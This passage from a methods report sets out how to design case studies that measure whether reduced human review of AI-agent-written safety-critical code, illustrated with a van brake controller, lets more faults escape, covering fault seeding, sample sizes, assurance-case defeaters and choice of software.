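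Case studies should also record how long the agent's tasks are. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) observes that when human checkpoints come at fixed points in a task, the number of agent actions between them grows with the task's duration. Two teams might therefore both "approve at release" while one lets its agent take 50 unexamined actions and the other 5,000.

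The agent's explanation of its work could also affect the result. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that reviewers who read an agent's explanation tend to accept its stated intent, which makes the review less independent. The study could test this by withholding the explanation from a random half of the reviews under the first regime.

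Some harm might appear only later. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study in which coding agents helped people finish an initial task, but those people understood the code less well and lost most of their advantage when they had to extend it without the agent. Engineers from each regime should therefore make a further change by hand a few months after the main comparison.

### Using hazard analysis to choose the faults

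If researchers plant whatever faults come to mind, they may choose ones that are easy to make and harmless on the road. A hazard analysis gives them a better starting point. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, looks for four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the brake pressure, they suggest faults such as these:

- **Needed but not provided:** the cap stays at its empty-van value after someone loads the van.
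- **Provided but not needed:** a false obstacle warning triggers full pressure.
- **Badly timed:** the cap rises only after the emergency stop has begun.
- **Wrong duration:** the controller releases the pressure before the van has stopped.

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, used STPA to decide when to corrupt the sensor data of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a simulator. They planted 5,640 faults this way and 5,640 at random times. Of the faults that took effect, 35.8 per cent of the STPA-guided ones led to a hazard, compared with 29.0 per cent of the random ones. But about a third of the STPA-guided faults never took effect, because the simulated drive didn't reach the chosen situation. Random timing produced more hazards overall, 1,634 against 1,316. The random faults also lasted until the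 end of the run, which may have made them more likely to cause hazards. These results modestly support guided selection, but they concern sensor failures rather than development mistakes. They also show why researchers should confirm that each planted fault can take effect before they count it as an escape.

Some planted faults should come from interactions between components that each meet their requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that complex systems often fail this way, through interactions nobody anticipated. In the van, one module might include the trailer in the load it reports, while the cap function adds the trailer's weight again. Each could pass a review against its own requirements, yet the cap would be too high.

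The hazard analysis will miss some hazards, and faults chosen from it won't cover them. The researchers should therefore take some faults from the maker's defect history and from mistakes coding agents have made on similar work.

Choosing dangerous faults also distorts the overall escape rate. Suppose 20 per cent of requirement faults escape but only 4 per cent of code faults do. If the researchers plant equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 12 per cent. If only one natural fault in ten is in the requirements, the realistic figure is

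0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 per cent.

The study should report each kind separately, so that a maker can recalculate the total for its own mix.

### The number of faults required

Suppose 5 per cent of faults escape under full review and 10 per cent under release approval. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The number of independent faults needed in each regime is

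n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90))² / 0.05² ≈ 434.

The 0.075 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. Comparing both reduced regimes with full review takes two comparisons, and either could produce a false result by chance. Halving the permitted error for each comparison corrects for this but raises the required number to about 526.

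Clustered faults require more again. If a reviewer is tired or misunderstands a change, they may miss every fault in it. For *m* faults per change whose detection has correlation ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The 434 faults become about 608 with five faults per change and a correlation of 0.1, and about 1,215 with ten faults per change and a correlation of 0.2. Results are also clustered by reviewer, so a study with one reviewer per regime can't separate the effect of the regime from the effect of the reviewer, however many faults it plants.

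A study can use fewer faults if it sends the same ones through every regime, with different reviewers each time. If 6 per cent of faults escaped only under release approval and 1 per cent only under full review, about 217 faults would be enough. This reduction disappears if the faults one regime misses are unrelated to those the other misses.

Showing that a reduced regime is at most 5 percentage points worse requires a different sample-size calculation. The study needs about 300 separate faults per regime if both true escape rates are 5 per cent, and about 570 if both are 10 per cent. A study sized only to detect a difference might therefore be too small to refute the claim.

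Planting 434 faults, one in every three changes, would require about 1,300 changes. At an hour per change, ten reviewers working five hours a week each would need 26 weeks just to read the code. Putting a fault in every change would cut this to about nine weeks, but reviewers would soon learn to expect one.

### Attacking the assurance case

Escapes measure how a regime handles known faults, but they don't test the argument the maker would put to an assessor. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for attacking that argument. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the assurance case. Someone then dismisses the doubt or makes it into a defeater, a specific reason why that part may fail. If investigation confirms the defeater, the maker must change the argument, and perhaps the product, or explain in writing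 why the remaining risk is tolerable. If investigation refutes it, the defeater can stay on record for later readers with the same doubt. The case is incomplete while any defeater is unresolved.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack.

| Type | Attacks | Example for the van | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
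| Rebutting | A claim | The cap is too low if the load signal fails while the van is empty | Cut the signal on a test rig |
| Undermining | Evidence | The agent that wrote the code also wrote the passing tests | Run those tests on versions with seeded faults |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Correct results at three loads do not imply correct results at every load | Prove the property for the whole range |

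An independent team would spend the same number of hours looking for flaws in the assurance case from each regime, taking the cases in random order. The study should then compare how many defeaters the investigations confirmed in each case and how serious they were. If the case from release approval holds up as well as the case from full review, the approvals it lacks would have added little to the argument. The team should also check all three cases against the same fixed list of doubts, because a less detailed case contains fewer statements to challenge.

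Counting resolved doubts is a poor substitute for examining them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that reports the number of resolved defeaters (doubts about the case) alongside the total, but doesn't define how much confidence each one adds. A van maker that resolves nine doubts out of ten would score higher than one that resolves five, even if the doubt it leaves unresolved is the lost load signal. A team could also improve its score by listing doubts that are easy to refute.

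The investigators need to keep consistent records. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a standard form. The form covers who raised the doubt, how they found it, which component it affects, why it matters, what the maker did and what risk remains. It also lists events that should reopen the question. A change of model would be one such event for the doubt about the van's tests. Gohar and colleagues tried the form on two example systems but have not tested it with users, so it is unclear whether it helps people find more flaws.

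### Combining smaller cases

Few companies could plant 434 faults per regime in one project, but five companies could each plant 90 per regime. If the true escape rates were 5 and 10 per cent, one company's estimate of the difference would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Combining the five companies' results would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points, provided the true difference is similar at each company.

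The analysis has to compare regimes within each company before combining the results. In this invented example, release approval does worse in both companies, but the raw totals make it look twice as good.

| | Escapes under full review | Escapes under release approval |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, difficult software | 80 of 400 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Company B, easy software | 2 of 100 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
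| Raw total | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |

The total is misleading because the company with difficult software used full review for most of its faults.

Cases can also support one another without pooling their numbers. Runeson and Höst describe two kinds of replication, in which researchers choose a case because they expect either similar results or a contrast for a stated reason. For example, if missing requirements cause most of the gap, the gap should be small for a lookup function with a complete specification and large for a function whose requirements keep changing. A large gap in both would count against that explanation.

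Researchers could later conduct a case survey, which codes published cases into a common dataset. *Teaching Literature Reviewing for Software Engineering Research* (2024) considers this easier than a full statistical meta-analysis, but warns that definitions of a case study vary. Yin would require evidence from several kinds of data, while others have accepted almost any account of the phenomenon. Yin's stricter rule is better for studying checkpoints, because a company's own account of its review process may describe its policy rather than what its reviewers actually do.

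### Which software to study

| Subject | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Open flight-control software, such as PX4 or ArduPilot | Simulators can reproduce sensor failures and bad weather without risk | Usually no certification file to assess |
| Open driver-assistance software, such as openpilot | A small safety layer with existing rules and tests | Its safe response to trouble is simpler than a brake controller's |
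| Open insulin-dosing software, such as Loop | Few inputs, and clear harm from too much or too little insulin | Judging the harm takes clinicians and realistic models of patients |
| Shadow run beside a certified project | Real requirements, engineers, assessors and records | Limited access, high cost and few natural faults |

openpilot is probably the most convenient place to begin. According to *Safety*, part of the documentation from its maker comma.ai, the project observes ISO 26262 guidelines and applies strict coding rules to its safety-relevant parts. Two main requirements came out of its hazard analysis. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that none of its functional safety depends on the neural network, so researchers could study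 the ordinary code that enforces the limits by itself.

That explanation also shows how openpilot differs from the van. In a system that requires an attentive driver, doing nothing is always a safe option. A brake controller has no such default, and agents and reviewers might find its trade-offs harder to get right. Openpilot also does not claim certification, so it is unsuitable for the missing-evidence test.

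A shadow run would be the most informative test. The company develops and releases its product as usual, while agents make the same changes in a separate copy under the reduced regimes. Nothing from the copy reaches a vehicle. The access this needs has some precedent, since Zinovyeva and colleagues deployed their coding assistant on active automotive projects, though they didn't run the work in parallel.

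Natural faults in a shadow run are harder to count than planted ones, because nobody knows how many there are. One estimate uses the overlap between two independent checks. If people find 30 faults, an automated reviewer finds 40, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is

30 × 40 / 20 = 60.

The two checks found 50 different faults between them, so about ten remain. If both tend to miss the same faults, the true number is higher. The estimate is least reliable for misread requirements, which matter most here. Some of these may surface only when the product is in use.

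A sensible plan would be to work out the seeding and blinding first on openpilot, where mistakes have smaller consequences, and then run the full design alongside a certified brake project.

### Objections to the design

The most obvious objection is that planted faults may be simpler than natural ones, or look out of place in the code around them. Runeson and Höst call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement represents what the researchers want to know. The researchers can check for it by mixing in faults that the maker once shipped by mistake and comparing how often reviewers find each kind. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of the planted faults and 70 per cent of the historical ones, the planted faults are too easy to find and the escape rates based on them are too low. The study could still rank the regimes, but only if both kinds of fault put them in the same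 order.

Models will also change during a study that lasts months. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that commercial models can change without a new version name. They cite a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. They recommend recording model versions and session logs, and including an open model, which researchers can freeze, as a baseline.

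The van case study should run the three regimes at the same time. If full review ran in spring and release approval in autumn, an improved model could make release approval look better than it was. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every week would reveal unannounced changes to the model. The measured escape rates will still go out of date quickly, but an explanation of how faults escaped should stay useful for longer, especially if the frozen model and its successor failed in the same way.

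Companies may refuse to publish their defects. In one of Runeson and Höst's studies, the company allowed percentages but not raw numbers. Percentages were enough for that study but would not be enough here. An escape rate of 10 per cent could come from one fault in ten, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 45 per cent, or from 43 in 430, which narrows the range to about 7 to 13 per cent. Publishing raw numbers would be easier to negotiate for planted faults, because publishing their number would disclose nothing about the product's own defects.

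A company's right to approve publication is a bigger problem, because if companies with poor results withdraw, the combined evidence will look too good. The contract should let a company remove confidential details but not suppress the result. The researchers should also publish the plan and thresholds before they start. Help Net Security describes a related proposal for AI developers, in which the public receives summary figures and a designated auditor receives the full data.

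Finally, reviewers may be more careful when they know someone is watching. Observing them secretly would be unethical because participants must give informed consent, but they can agree in advance to receive planted faults without knowing when. Researchers can also compare reading times and comments from before and during the study. Any remaining effect probably favours full review, which has the most human steps. If release approval still does as well, that finding is stronger, but if full review does better, part of its advantage may last only as long as the study.
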